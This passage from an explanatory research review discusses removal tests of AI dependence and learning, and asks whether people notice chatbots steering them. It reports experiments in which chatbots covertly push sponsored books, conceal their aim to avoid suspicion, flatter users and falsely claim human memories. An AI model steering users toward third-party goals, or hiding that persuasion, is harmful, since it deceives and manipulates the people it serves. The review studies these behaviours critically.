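Dependence questionnaires can record the programmer's belief that he could stop using AI, but only taking the AI away can test it. A removal test measures people's performance or behaviour after they lose access to the AI. In its full form, researchers first measure what everyone can do alone. They then give the AI to a random half while everyone practises, withdraw it, and set both halves the same unaided test. These are invented results for a lesson on fractions:

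| Average score | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI during practice | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| No AI | 60% | 66% | 70% |

The AI group's score fell by 28 points when the AI was taken away, but that shows only that the AI had been helping. The effect of practising with the AI rather than alone is the 8-point gap between the groups on the final test. The AI group still ended 2 points above its own starting score, so it lost no skill but learned less than it would have by practising alone. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, names both quantities. "Tool-removal cost" is how much better people do with the AI than without it at a given moment, and Trattner stresses that it does not measure lost skill or dependence. The "epistemic transfer effect" is how much earlier use of the AI changes what people can later do alone on new problems.

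The 90 percent in the table is weak evidence of a person's ability because it is the joint score of the person and the AI. A student who copies every answer from the AI and a student who solves each problem and asks the AI to check it can both score 90.

### Four reasons for a lower score

A gap on the final test doesn't show why the AI group did worse. There are at least four possible reasons, and researchers need a different comparison to detect each.

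| Reason | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| People lost a skill they had | Their own unaided scores before and after, set against the change in a group without AI over the same period |
| They never learned the skill | Their scores against those of people who practised without AI, and of people who didn't practise |
| They gave up sooner | Skipped problems and time spent, with and without payment for correct answers |
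| Losing the tool annoyed or distracted them | A group that loses some other useful help, and a second test a day or more later |

Lost skill is unlikely to explain the results of a short experiment, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. It is a more serious possibility for professionals who use AI for months.

### Skills people never learned

The best-known removal test took place in high-school mathematics classes. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, final results published in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students access to AI tutors based on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints designed with teachers instead of complete solutions. Grades on practice problems rose by 48 percent with GPT Base and 127 percent with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the chatbots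 away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17 percent lower than students who had never had a chatbot (for example, 41.5 out of 100 if the students without a chatbot averaged 50).

GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this isn't evidence of better learning, because students who more than doubled their practice grades did not clearly outperform the control group when working alone. Similarly, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* that, among 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs, an AI tutor raised homework scores but had no significant effect on exam scores. Asking students what they have learned can't replace testing them, because those who used AI in the high-school trial were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge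 at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python package for running several operations at once, so the experiment tested the learning of a new skill, not the loss of an old one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of the available points.

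The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. It did worse on the quiz even though all of its members finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

The pilot studies showed that people in removal tests may not stop using the AI. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. If people use AI while practising, the two groups become more alike, and if they use it during the quiz, the quiz no longer measures unaided ability. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people complied.

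Access to AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 points higher than the control group's average of 56.3 percent. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the control group's 50.0 percent, so a little over half of the gain remained. Graders also rated their second essays, written without AI, 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group's.

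The difference from the other experiments is probably due in large part to what the students were learning. Developers and mathematics students learn largely by solving problems, so an AI that solves the problems takes away their practice. The undergraduates needed to understand a text, and most of those who used AI asked it to explain concepts. Students who were allowed AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The test also affected their pay, which gave them a reason to learn the material instead of only finishing the essay.

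Gains faded among students who mainly had the AI write for them, but these were only 9 percent of AI users, about seven people. They chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the subject from the start.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether people stopped trying and whether they got answers right. In three experiments, Americans recruited online worked through a series of problems, and a random half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

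| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. The rule helped remove 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the people left in the control group were stronger. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people using an unaided test before practice, which removed about 12 percent of each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped could now be due to chance.

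The reading experiment also used an unaided question to decide whom to exclude. Its AI group solved 13 percentage points fewer problems than the control group and skipped 7 points more. The control group solved about 90 percent of the problems it attempted. If the AI group had solved its extra skipped problems at that rate, it would have gained about 6 points, so skipping can explain only part of the gap. Its effect is probably smaller than 6 points, because people are more likely to skip problems they can't solve. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, which could reflect less practice or less careful reading.

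Liu and colleagues also tried to rule out the disruption of losing a tool as an explanation. In the last two experiments, the control group had a sidebar with solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips, and it disappeared at the same moment as the AI. The change on the screen was similar for both groups, but losing a list of tips is much less annoying than losing an assistant that answers every question. A control group that loses a helpful human tutor would be a better match.

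It is also unclear how well skipping measures persistence when something is at stake. People who are paid the same whether or not they skip may skip out of boredom and still work hard on an exam that matters to them. Paying a random half of each group for correct answers would show whether the difference between the groups remains.

### Who asks for help

Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows why it is risky to compare people by how they chose to use the AI. After losing it, those who said they had used it mainly for direct answers solved 65 percent of the problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. People who hadn't used the AI had almost the same experience as the control group, which solved only 77 percent. They probably did better because they were more able or more motivated, although a short test of easy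 fractions beforehand had found no significant difference between the groups. Differences in ability or motivation could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of AI use have the same problem, with even fewer people. The two developers who had the AI write code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent on the quiz, while the four who delegated everything to the AI averaged 39 percent.

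*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports both a randomised and a self-selected comparison. In the study, 124 people arranged six objects in the order required by a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, and then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's correct position, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

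In the randomised comparison, all three groups were about equally accurate in the final phase. People who had been offered cheap help took longer per puzzle (112 seconds) than those without AI (92) or those offered expensive help (87). On a measure combining speed and accuracy, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute over the experiment and the cheap-help group by 1.32, but chance could easily produce that gap.

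AI looks worse when people are compared by whether they asked for help. Those who asked at least once placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final phase, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. But 33 of the 75 people who never asked could have done so and chose not to, presumably often because they found the puzzles manageable. People who struggled were more likely to ask, and would probably have been slower in the final phase anyway. The randomised comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that cheap help left people slower but no less accurate.

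Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, after adjusting for their initial ability. The number of requests for help had no such relationship with improvement. They describe the first result as an association because they didn't assign people to work alone for longer. The interval for that result only just excludes zero.

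### Corrected beliefs and unaided judgement

The chatbot in Costello and colleagues' experiments reduced people's belief in particular conspiracy theories. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, adapted its instructions to test whether people also get better at spotting false claims by themselves. In each of three online sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, and discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. They then judged the same headlines again, followed by new ones without help.

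People who were wrong at first changed their judgement in 81 percent of conversations with the chatbot, and accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 points. But people's unaided accuracy on new items, measured immediately after they used the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the fall came from people accepting fabricated items as real.

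Rani and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy right after the conversations as a possible decline in long-term ability, but their other measure gives little support for that. A lasting loss of skill should also lower accuracy at the start of each session, when people hadn't used the chatbot for two weeks. That accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the interval (−15.3 to +1.7) includes zero. The larger fall right after the conversations could come from tiredness, or from people checking less carefully once they were used to the chatbot doing it for them.

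The study had no comparison group that judged the news for a month without the chatbot, so even the larger fall may have little to do with AI. People might have become bored, or the last session's items might have been harder. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which could also have affected the results. The study shows that a high belief-change score can come without any measurable improvement in judgement. For example, someone can learn from a chatbot that one photograph is fake without learning how to examine others.

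### Changes over months and years

Random assignment is rare in research on professionals who already have a skill. The most prominent study of such professionals, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, measured how often doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Trattner reports that the rate was 28.4 percent before the medical centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards.

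A fall of that size is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it, because the patients may have differed. If 40 percent of the earlier patients had adenomas and doctors found 71 percent of those cases, the detection rate would be 28.4 percent. If 31.5 percent of the later patients had adenomas, equally skilled doctors would have a detection rate of 22.4 percent. Doctors may have started using AI for the patients they considered most at risk, leaving lower-risk patients for the colonoscopies without it. Workloads may also have changed.

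Researchers could track centres that didn't introduce AI over the same months, but a better test would randomly choose which doctors get AI and later have all of them work without it. Researchers would still need to check whether doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas or were simply looking less carefully.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of problem within the same students' coursework, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste the word problems into a chatbot, but the graph problems require them to manipulate a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative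 to graph problems (interval 2 to 44 percent). A fall of that size would lower a 60 percent success rate to about 53 percent.

On unsupervised tests, the same method showed an 85 percent rise in the odds. A teacher who saw only those scores would conclude that students were getting better at word problems.

General changes in students or teaching should largely cancel out, because both kinds of problem come from the same platform and period. But a change that affected only word problems, such as weaker reading, could also explain lower scores on supervised word problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the rise in unsupervised scores makes such explanations unlikely, but students who used AI on those tests would score higher whatever had caused the supervised decline. The fall in study time is better evidence that students were using AI, since response times on supervised tests showed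 no similar change.

### How soon after removal researchers tested people

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and Wu and colleagues did so after a short break. Shen and Tamkin quizzed developers on concepts they had used only a few minutes earlier, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and Rani and colleagues took their start-of-session measure two weeks after people had last used the chatbot.

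An immediate test can't distinguish a lasting difference from a temporary one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the harm they found might disappear within hours. Some of it could also grow, since people who skipped the practice may forget what little they learned sooner than people who solved the problems themselves. These experiments also don't show what happens when people use AI every day for years. Liu and colleagues think small losses might accumulate, but people might also learn when they need to practise alone.

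Testing everyone again after a day and after a month would show whether the gap closes. Researchers could also give both groups the same short lesson before the last test to see how quickly the AI group catches up. Two developers might both fail a quiz on the Trio library today, but one who can learn it in an hour is in a much better position than one who can no longer learn a new library without help.

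## Whether people notice that an AI is steering them

Researchers say a chatbot is steering someone when it pushes her toward an outcome that someone other than the user has chosen, such as a sale for an advertiser. A user who knows this is happening can look up the chatbot's claims, ask somebody else or close the window. To measure whether people notice steering, researchers first have to decide what counts as noticing, because a person can see one part of the influence and miss the rest.

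### Four things to notice

| What a person may notice | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Her partner is an AI | Were you talking with a person or an AI? |
| It wants her to do or believe something | Did you notice any bias in the recommendations? |
| It is pushing particular content | Which of these books did it seem to favour? |
| One of its claims is false | Did your partner lie or make things up? |

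A shopper who opens a chatbot knows that it is an AI, but she may not suspect that it is meant to sell her something. Even if she knows which book it is promoting, she may still believe its false claim that the book won a prize.

People seem to be especially bad at noticing false claims. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (the correlation of 0.05 mentioned earlier), and false claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling they had learned a lot. There were differences in accuracy to notice, since some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. But a single rating of a whole conversation is a crude measure. A better test would show people individual claims from their own conversation, some true and some false, and ask them to pick out the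 false ones.

Asking people whether their partner was an AI can also put the idea into their heads. Those who had never considered it will look for signs from the first message if they take part again. Many of these participants had several conversations, so the question could have affected the later ones. The researchers had people rate how human-like their partner seemed, which gives less away than a direct question but can't show what share of people knew they were talking with an AI.

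### A bookshop with hidden promotions

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports the largest test described here of whether people notice steering. In it, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A computer randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20 percent of the time. Participants answered questions about bias only after they had chosen, so the questions couldn't affect their choice.

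People used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Another was a chatbot that showed its sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three were chatbots told to push the sponsored books hard. Of these, one hid its aim, one came with a warning and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, and one had extra instructions to avoid arousing suspicion.

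| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot avoiding suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

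A chatbot instructed to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. Replacing a search engine with a neutral chatbot made little difference, so the effect came from the instructions to persuade. The five leading models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly.

Part of the steering was easy to miss. The persuading chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it often added caveats to the others or described them in a flat sentence. A shopper watching for a sales pitch may not wonder why the other books sound dull. Conversations in which the chatbot used these tactics more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but this is only an association because the researchers didn't control how often it used each tactic.

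### How the detection score works

After choosing a book, people answered yes or no to whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of the books from their session and marked the ones that the system had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of marked books that were really sponsored. Everyone who said no scored zero. The average score is therefore a product:

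detection score = share who reported bias × average accuracy among them

For the persuading chatbot, this is 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9 percent.

The overall score of about 18 percent doesn't show whether shoppers failed to notice the bias or failed to identify the favoured books. It would have been about the same if every shopper had reported bias and then marked books almost at random. In fact, 78 percent reported no bias, and those who did report it were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured. Separate scores are more useful because the two failures have different remedies. A company could help shoppers who don't notice bias by telling them that a promotion exists, and those who notice it but can't identify the favoured products by showing them which ones the promotion covers.

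Accuracy in this sense is also generous. Someone who saw three sponsored books and marked only one of them would score 100 percent.

Results from the labelled version show a problem with the question about bias. About 60 percent of that group reported no bias, although they had read a warning and been shown labels throughout. Some may have overlooked the labels, and others may have decided that an openly marked advertisement isn't bias. The researchers suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was arguing. Asking "Was the assistant promoting any of these books?" would have come closer to what the researchers wanted to know.

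### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of people who say they noticed steering, which was 22.3 percent for the persuading chatbot. Some people would report steering by any chatbot, because they distrust AI or because being asked makes them suspect it. The false alarm rate is the share who report steering by a chatbot that favours no side. If it were 20 percent, a detection rate of 22.3 percent would mean that hardly anyone had noticed the steering. If it were 2 percent, almost all the reports would be genuine.

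Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for the bookshop, because every version promoted something. The search engine comes closest to a shop without steering. Of its users, 11.7 percent reported bias, and the books they marked were sponsored about as often as random picks would be, so most of them were probably guessing. Their reports still weren't false alarms, because the sponsored books did sit at the top of the page. Among neutral chatbot users who reported bias, accuracy was 37.6 percent (interval 23.1 to 52.0), which suggests a few had noticed the order of the books.

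The participants may also have been more suspicious than ordinary shoppers, since the researchers recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Greater suspicion would raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

Psychologists who study perception combine the two rates into one measure of how well people can tell the difference:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

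Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell steering from its absence. At a d′ of 1, someone with no bias toward either answer would be right 69 percent of the time if half of the chatbots were steering. Suppose one group detects steering 30 percent of the time with 15 percent false alarms, and another detects it 60 percent of the time with 40 percent false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 0.5. The second group detects steering twice as often because it says yes more readily, but it is no better at telling the difference.

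If the neutral chatbot's 10.7 percent is used as the missing false alarm rate, d′ is 0.48 for the persuading chatbot and 0.19 for the one avoiding suspicion. Someone with no tendency to favor either answer would then be right about 59 percent of the time with the first and 54 percent with the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same calculation gives 0.99 for the labelled version, but this may be too high, because a warning may make people readier to report bias even in a shop that has none, and the users of the neutral chatbot had read no warning. Measuring how much of the rise from 22.3 to 39.9 percent came from better detection would require a group that read the warning and then used an unbiased chatbot.

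Studies are also hard to compare without a false alarm rate. In the 2024 experiment in which a chatbot steered people toward a particular book, about 61 percent guessed that it had been steering them. That chatbot may have steered people more obviously than the ones in the bookshop did, or its users may have been more inclined to say they had been steered.

### Choosing again after learning the truth

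The bookshop experiment also tested how people respond when they learn its purpose and which books were sponsored. After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers offered only $1 because almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when it was $2. Between 30 and 39 percent of people kept their book in each version of the shop, and the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

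*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* concludes that people largely stood by their choices even after learning how the chatbot had influenced them. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points among search engine users, which could be due to chance. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points with each of the three persuading chatbots.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. About 152 of the 404 people who used the persuading chatbot kept their book at first. Once they knew the truth, 26 of them switched to the cash, while five switched from the cash to the book. These figures include people who hadn't chosen a sponsored book and so had learned nothing bad about theirs. If sponsored books made up the same 61 percent of the books people kept, there were about 93 of them. If all 26 people who gave up their book had a sponsored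 one, 28 percent of those 93 changed their minds.

The choice between a book and a dollar is also an odd way to find out whether people regret being steered. A shopper might prefer the promoted novel to $1 and still wish she had picked another one. Letting people return to the catalogue would have shown this directly.

Some of the fall may have come from the debriefing itself. The fall was almost as large for people who had seen the warning and labels all along (5.0 points) as for people who had seen neither (5.2 points), so learning that some books were sponsored can't explain all of it. People who used the neutral chatbot, which hadn't argued for anything, also gave up books. The researchers suggest that people were pushing back against an attempt to manipulate them, but wanting to look independent in front of the researchers would have the same effect.

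### Whether telling people protects them

Shoppers already know "Sponsored" labels from search engines, but the labels gave them little protection here. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels (interval −12.6 to +1.1), so the true effect could be a useful reduction or nothing. The researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with separate groups of volunteers. People weren't randomly assigned to one or the other, so any difference between the groups adds to the uncertainty. The labelled chatbot also argued as hard as the unlabelled one, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

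In experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and compared them with 333 people who had the usual conversation. The AI still reduced belief among those who were told, and the researchers considered its effect robust to the disclosure. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate reduction in the effect. The planned groups of about 150 and 350 people would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

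Disclosure worked better in the political experiments described earlier, where a warning cut the AI's effect by about 46 percent and a card quoting the chatbot's hidden instructions also weakened it.

The difference may depend on whether the AI offers evidence that people can still judge for themselves once they know its aim. In the conspiracy experiments it did, and its effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments. Similarly, a patient who learns that her doctor wants her to stop smoking has as much reason as before to believe the doctor's figures. A political chatbot told to hide its goal loses more influence when people learn of it, because they then have reason to ask what the chatbot left out. If a disclosure doesn't reduce an AI's effect, it may have failed, or it may have left people free to accept good arguments, and researchers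 can't tell which from the size of the effect.

Labels that identify a message only as AI-written do less to help people notice that an AI is steering them, because they don't disclose the AI's purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

### A barking dog

If disclosure protects people by making them notice steering, the people who resist it should also be the ones who can point to it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and resisting separately. They had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot, which followed instructions to manipulate them in ten of its 28 messages. For example, it flattered the user, claimed to have human memories, or praised one hotel at length and described its rival in one plain sentence. Participants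 made a decision after each of these ten messages, and they could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

The researchers randomly divided people into five groups of 30. One group had no help, and two read a briefing on manipulative tactics before they started. The other two saw an animated dog beside the chat, which barked and showed a warning whenever a separate AI detected manipulation.

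| Help | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged the manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

People with the dismissible warning followed the steering in about five decisions out of ten, compared with seven for people without help. This was the only difference in either column that chance couldn't easily explain. Half of the people without help chose the more expensive hotel with worse ratings, compared with 13 percent of those with the dismissible warning. Yet 80 percent of all participants flagged nothing. Afterwards, people with the dismissible warning rated how much manipulation was present at 3.1 out of 7, slightly below the 3.5 in the group without help.

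Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct outcomes. The flags are weak evidence for this, because someone whose dog has just barked at a message has little reason to flag it too. People without a briefing may also have been unsure what to flag. And since everyone could see the flag button, even the group without help had a hint that some messages might be manipulative. The final ratings are stronger evidence, because people who had seen repeated warnings still didn't report more manipulation than people who had seen none.

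Compliance may also have fallen because frequent warnings made shoppers turn down suggestions in general. For each person in the dismissible-warning group, the warning appeared on about nine of the ten manipulative messages and about four of the 18 ordinary ones. Most of those four were probably mistakes, since two human coders each found manipulation in only 2 percent of a sample of ordinary messages. The compliance rate covers only the steered decisions, so it can't show whether people also rejected good advice, which research on advice-taking calls underreliance.

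The researchers also compared the kinds of manipulation. People flagged claims of human feelings or memories most often (14 percent of the time) but still followed 73 percent of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged flattery only 4 percent of the time and followed it 77 percent of the time. These differences may not be due to the tactics alone, because the decisions also differed. For example, little is at stake in agreeing to a museum visit after a compliment.

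### Why comparing people who noticed with people who didn't misleads

Simply comparing shoppers who reported bias with shoppers who didn't may not show whether noticing steering protects people. Those who reported bias might choose fewer sponsored books because they differ from the others in some other way, just as people who ask an AI for help probably differ from people who don't.

Suppose 400 people use a chatbot that pushes one product. A hundred of them are wary of AI. Half of the wary people notice the push, and 30 percent of those who notice choose the product, as do 30 percent of those who don't. The other 300 people are trusting. Thirty of them notice, and 70 percent choose the product in both groups. Noticing has no effect on anyone in this example. Yet 36 of the 80 people who noticed choose the product, or 45 percent, compared with 204 of the 320 who didn't, or 64 percent. The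 19-point gap exists only because wary people are more likely to notice the push and less likely to choose the product.

Trust in AI could well play this part in real data. In the study with the barking dog, people who trusted AI more followed the steering more often (correlation 0.22) and reported less manipulation afterwards (−0.33). The study measured trust only at the end, so the conversation may have influenced how much trust people reported.

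The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a heavy-handed chatbot is easier to notice and may sell more. In the bookshop, the chatbot told to avoid suspicion was detected less often than the one without that instruction, and it also persuaded fewer people. Someone who combined the two groups and compared people who noticed with people who didn't might wrongly conclude that noticing made shoppers more likely to buy.

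Randomly assigning which participants receive a disclosure avoids both errors. The difference between the groups' choices is the effect of telling people, which may differ from the effect of noticing, because some people ignore what they read and others notice the steering without being told.

Researchers can estimate the effect of noticing by dividing a disclosure's effect on choices by its effect on noticing. In the bookshop, the warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share of people who reported bias by 17.6 points. If the disclosure worked only by making more people notice, those extra people became, on average, about 32 points less likely to choose a sponsored book (5.7 ÷ 0.176). The interval is wide, from about −72 to +6 points, even if the 17.6 is exact. The assumption that disclosure works only through noticing can also fail. The dismissible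 warning changed people's choices without a detectable rise in flags or reported manipulation, and dividing by an effect on noticing close to zero gives a meaningless answer.

The most useful experiment would randomly assign both the steering and the disclosure. One group would use a chatbot that pushes certain products, a second group would use one that doesn't, and half of each group would read a warning first. Comparing the choices of warned and unwarned people in the first group would show how well the warning protects against steering, and the same comparison in the second group would show how much good advice it leads people to refuse. The second group's answers to the question about bias would also provide the missing false alarm rates, with and without the warning.

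## Whether people can tell that their own view has moved

A person can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still believe that it has failed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people rated their agreement that their conversation partner had been trying to influence their opinion at 4.87 out of 7 on average. To learn whether people think they were persuaded, researchers ask a separate question, such as "Did this conversation change your mind?", and call the answer self-assessed influence.

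### Why the two figures can't be subtracted

Suppose 100 people argue with an AI. Their ratings move by 10 points on average compared with a control group, and 20 percent of them say that the AI influenced them. These results don't show that the other 80 percent changed their minds without knowing it, because the average doesn't tell us how many people moved. At least three different situations would produce both results.

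| Who moved | Who reported influence | Who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, by 50 points each | The same 20 | Nobody |
| All 100, by 10 points each | 20 of them | 80 people who missed a change |
| 20 people, by 50 points each | 20 other people | 20 who missed a change and 20 who imagined one |

Only the second of the three possibilities fits the tempting conclusion. The experiment measures only the AI's average effect, so it can't show which one happened. Even after a neutral chat, some people would say it had influenced them, so researchers need the control group's answers to the same question.

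Perceived and measured influence are better compared in the same units, so researchers could ask each person how many points she thinks the conversation moved her. If the average answer is 4 points in the AI group and 1 in the control group, people attribute 3 points to the AI's persuasion. If the measured effect is 10 points, the AI group as a whole has underestimated the AI's influence by 7. Some members may have judged their own change correctly or overestimated it.

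Researchers can also randomly assign people to two versions of an AI, one more persuasive than the other, and check whether those who used the more persuasive version report being influenced more. This shows whether people's reports respond to real differences in influence, even if a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points of belief change.

### What psychologists learned from shoppers and card tricks

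In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. When asked for their reasons, people often give a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would. In one of the paper's examples, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. About 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

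Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that such experiments ask people for something they can't know. Only someone who compares many shoppers can see the effect of position. If position had no effect, about 25 percent would have chosen the right-hand pair. So if position drew some people to that pair and put no one off it, 25 of every 40 who chose it would have done so anyway, and their denials were correct. The other 15 were wrong but couldn't have known it from their own experience. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added in 1980 that people report accurately on what they are thinking about at the moment, and much less accurately when asked later to explain a cause. These replies leave Nisbett and Wilson with the narrower point that someone's denial is poor evidence that nothing influenced her.

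In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People usually accepted the swapped photograph and gave reasons for choosing it. The researchers called this "choice blindness". According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the explanations for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotion. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence about how someone came to a view.

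The same trick works with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of people's answers to moral questions, then asked them to discuss those answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' answers during a Swedish election campaign, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. People noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes.

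Later work suggests that some people notice more than they report. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* notes that people in the face experiment had detected 13 percent of swaps when counted at the time, but 30 percent when counted at the end. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents changes in people's pupils and behaviour as evidence that they covertly detect swaps. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't detected the change. They call this "unconscious detection", but people may miss changes most often on questions where their confidence was already low. Unlike the Swedish study, theirs found no change in voting intentions.

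Choice blindness also differs from failing to notice that one's own view has changed. In choice blindness experiments, a researcher gives people a false record of their choice, and they have to contradict the researcher to point out the error. Someone whose view changed after talking with an AI has no false record, only their present view and their memory of the earlier one.

### A writing assistant, product summaries and stock tips

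Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early AI experiment on this question, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences in ways that favoured one side. Afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

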